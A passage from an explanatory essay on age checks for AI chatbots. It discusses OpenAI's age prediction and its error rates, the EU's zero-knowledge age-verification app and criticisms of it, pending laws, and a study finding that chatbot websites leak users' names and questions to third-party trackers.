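OpenAI began using age prediction on its consumer plans in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). By August it was moving every user it judged to be under 18 into ChatGPT for Teens (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version doesn't use romantic language or imply that the chatbot has feelings. OpenAI's earlier safeguards for these users also blocked graphic violence and depictions of self-harm, The Decoder reported.

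Age estimation can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors, and reducing one error usually increases the other. According to the news digest Briefly, OpenAI's system mistook minors for adults 12% of the time. The rate at which it mistakes adults for minors matters more for disclosure, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been placed in the teen version, and that frustrated users worried that fixing the mistake would invade their privacy.

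Because most users are adults, even a low error rate affects many of them. If 10% of 100 million users are under 18 and the system wrongly flags 2% of adults, 1.8 million adults are wrongly flagged.

| | Treated as under 18 | Treated as adults |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18 (10 million) | 8.8 million | 1.2 million |
| Adults (90 million) | 1.8 million | 88.2 million |

About one in six people in the teen version would be an adult. If a quarter of those adults refused to verify their age, 450,000 would stay in it and might get more guarded answers about drugs, sex or self-harm than they need.

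These errors may affect people who are trying to protect themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes a similar system at Discord in *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*. Discord estimates age from account history, device data and activity, and asks people for a face scan or an ID if it has too little information and they want to avoid the teen settings. Someone who opens a new account to ask one painful question has no account history. ChatGPT also considers how long an account has existed, so the nurse might be more likely to face a check on a new account than on the one she uses for recipes.

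Age estimation doesn't help identify dangerous adults, so the break-even condition hardly applies to it. It protects children by giving them a safer product, and it probably makes most adults only slightly less candid.

### Proving an age without giving a name

An attribute proof offers similar protection to children without analysing what people talk about. The simplest kind, such as Anthropic's check through Yoti, depends on trust in a contractor. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, depends less on trust. The European Commission has designed an app that uses one. European Commission's *Threat Model*, a technical account of what could go wrong, describes how it works:

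1. The user installs the app and proves her age once to an approved issuer, such as a bank or a post office. She can use an electronic ID, or a passport whose photograph software compares with her face.
2. The issuer sends her phone a batch of about 30 digitally signed statements that she is over 18. They contain no name or date of birth and last for up to three months.
3. When a website asks for her age, it sends the phone a random number that it has never used before.
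4. The app shows her which site is asking, and she approves the request with a PIN, a fingerprint or her face.
5. The phone computes a proof that it holds a statement signed by an approved issuer, and mixes in the random number so that nobody can reuse the proof elsewhere.
6. The site checks the proof against a public list of approved issuers. It learns that she is over 18, and the issuer doesn't learn that she visited.

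The fifth step is the most important because the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a genuine digital signature without revealing it. A signature is a unique string of data, so two sites that saw it could compare records and recognise the same person. An issuer that had kept a copy could even match it to her name. To keep the signature hidden, the phone commits to the data in scrambled form, then answers mathematical challenges that it could answer reliably only if the signature were genuine. If a cheat had a 50% chance of passing each challenge, the chance of passing 20 would be about one in a million. In practice, the phone derives the challenges from its own commitment in a way it can't control and sends everything in a single message.

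EFF objects that an issuer could track every use of a credential. The European Commission's design prevents this in normal use because the site never contacts the issuer. The objection is stronger for phones that can't compute the cryptographic proof. These phones send a plain signed statement instead, and use each statement only once. An issuer that secretly kept copies of the statements could work with a website to identify a visitor. The Commission rates this risk as low because issuers are regulated, so these users' privacy depends more on the law than on cryptography.

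Enrolment also exposes personal data. Biometric Update describes a demonstration in which the phone compared the passport with a video selfie without sending anything to anyone else. The Commission's threat model says that a finished app must involve a server, because the phone's owner could tamper with a check done only on the phone. Issuers are supposed to discard the images afterwards, but the design can't force them to.

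EFF's practical criticisms are stronger. It reported that the zero-knowledge feature worked only in a demonstration version, and that a researcher's browser extension made the system accept the same "over-18" token repeatedly. According to the European Commission's *EU Age Verification Blueprint*, in August 2026 the specification made zero-knowledge proofs the standard method, with plain statements as a fallback. But the specification doesn't show what each national app does. The Commission accepts that no version can stop a willing adult from passing a check for a child.

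The app is close to release but not yet in general use. The European Commission says it began a pilot in July 2025 and called the app technically ready in April 2026. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) said in September that the Commission expected the app to be available throughout the EU by the end of the year. In November, the Commission added instructions for testing the Danish and French versions and said seven countries were piloting the system before making it available. Once released, the app will help only people who download it, set it up and use it when asked, as PPC Land points out.

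AI companies in Europe may soon have to check users' ages. The European Commission's proposed Kids Act would extend age checks to AI services as well as social media, according to *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026), but the member states and the European Parliament have yet to approve it. *EU-Länder haben Bedenken zum Kids Act* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Estonia opposes age limits altogether and that Germany is among the countries with doubts about making parents prove custody. In the United States, Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's draft regulations would accept largely the same methods as California's, including cryptographic proofs. New York requires a method that either needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous, and cryptographic proofs could meet that requirement.

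Attribute proofs make bans harder to enforce. The EU app is designed so that websites cannot recognise a returning visitor, so a banned user can open a new account and prove her age again. Cryptographers can build credentials that give each person a single lasting code for each service, different from her codes for other services. A provider could then recognise someone it had banned without learning who she was. This would provide much of the benefit of ID checks against repeat offenders and bulk accounts, though the police would still have to trace the user in the ordinary way.

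### Names that leak without an ID check

An attribute proof protects a user's name only during the age check. Chatbot websites can reveal the name in other ways, as Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracking Conversations*, a test of 20 popular chatbots. They opened an account on each, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded everything the browser sent.

| What the website sent to other companies | Chatbots (of 20) |
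|---|---|
| Information of any kind | 17 |
| The web address or code of the conversation | 15 |
| Readable text of the question and the answer | 3 |

The three that sent readable text, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent it to Microsoft Clarity, which records what visitors see so that website owners can study how people use their pages. The recordings also captured the user's name and email address from the screen. All three companies name some outside recipients in their privacy policies, but not Clarity.

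Larger companies revealed less, but they still revealed some user data. Claude's website contained a customer support tool from Intercom, which received the user's name and email address as soon as the chat page loaded, even if the user never asked for support. Because Claude put a keyword from the question in the page title, Intercom also received the word "pregnancy". Intercom is a contractor, not an advertiser, and Jazlan and colleagues credit Anthropic's policy with listing many of the outside companies on its website. Still, an outside company had a name and a sensitive topic for the same person without any ID check.

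The researchers typed one question into each chatbot using Chrome, which blocks fewer trackers than some other browsers. They did not test mobile apps. Seven of the chatbots offer a private mode, and the researchers found that none of the seven sent any identity or conversation content to outside companies in that mode. Private mode might therefore protect the nurse more today than an attribute proof would.

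These leaks mean that an ID check takes away less anonymity than users may think. It still does some harm, because users can't falsify or abandon a verified name as they can an email address. But if a legislator required zero-knowledge proofs and ignored tracking, websites would still give away the names that the proofs were meant to protect.

### Whether users believe the protection

Attribute proofs preserve candor only if users trust them. Users can't check the mathematics themselves, and experts publicly disagree about whether the proofs deserve trust. The Commission calls its app "completely anonymous", but Tech Policy Press questions that promise. According to EFF, more than 400 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that online age checks would do more harm than good even with privacy built in.

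The earlier evidence is mixed. People interviewed about HIV testing seemed to trust a code to protect them. But in Louisiana, where Pornhub checked only users' ages, searches for the site fell about as much as they did in places where it closed.

Timing may matter more than explanation. With the EU app, the nurse could have proved her age at a post office two months earlier, and would only have to approve a request on her phone. That should feel less like identification than showing her driving licence to a camera just before she asks, so it may deter fewer people from asking even when both methods give the company the same information.
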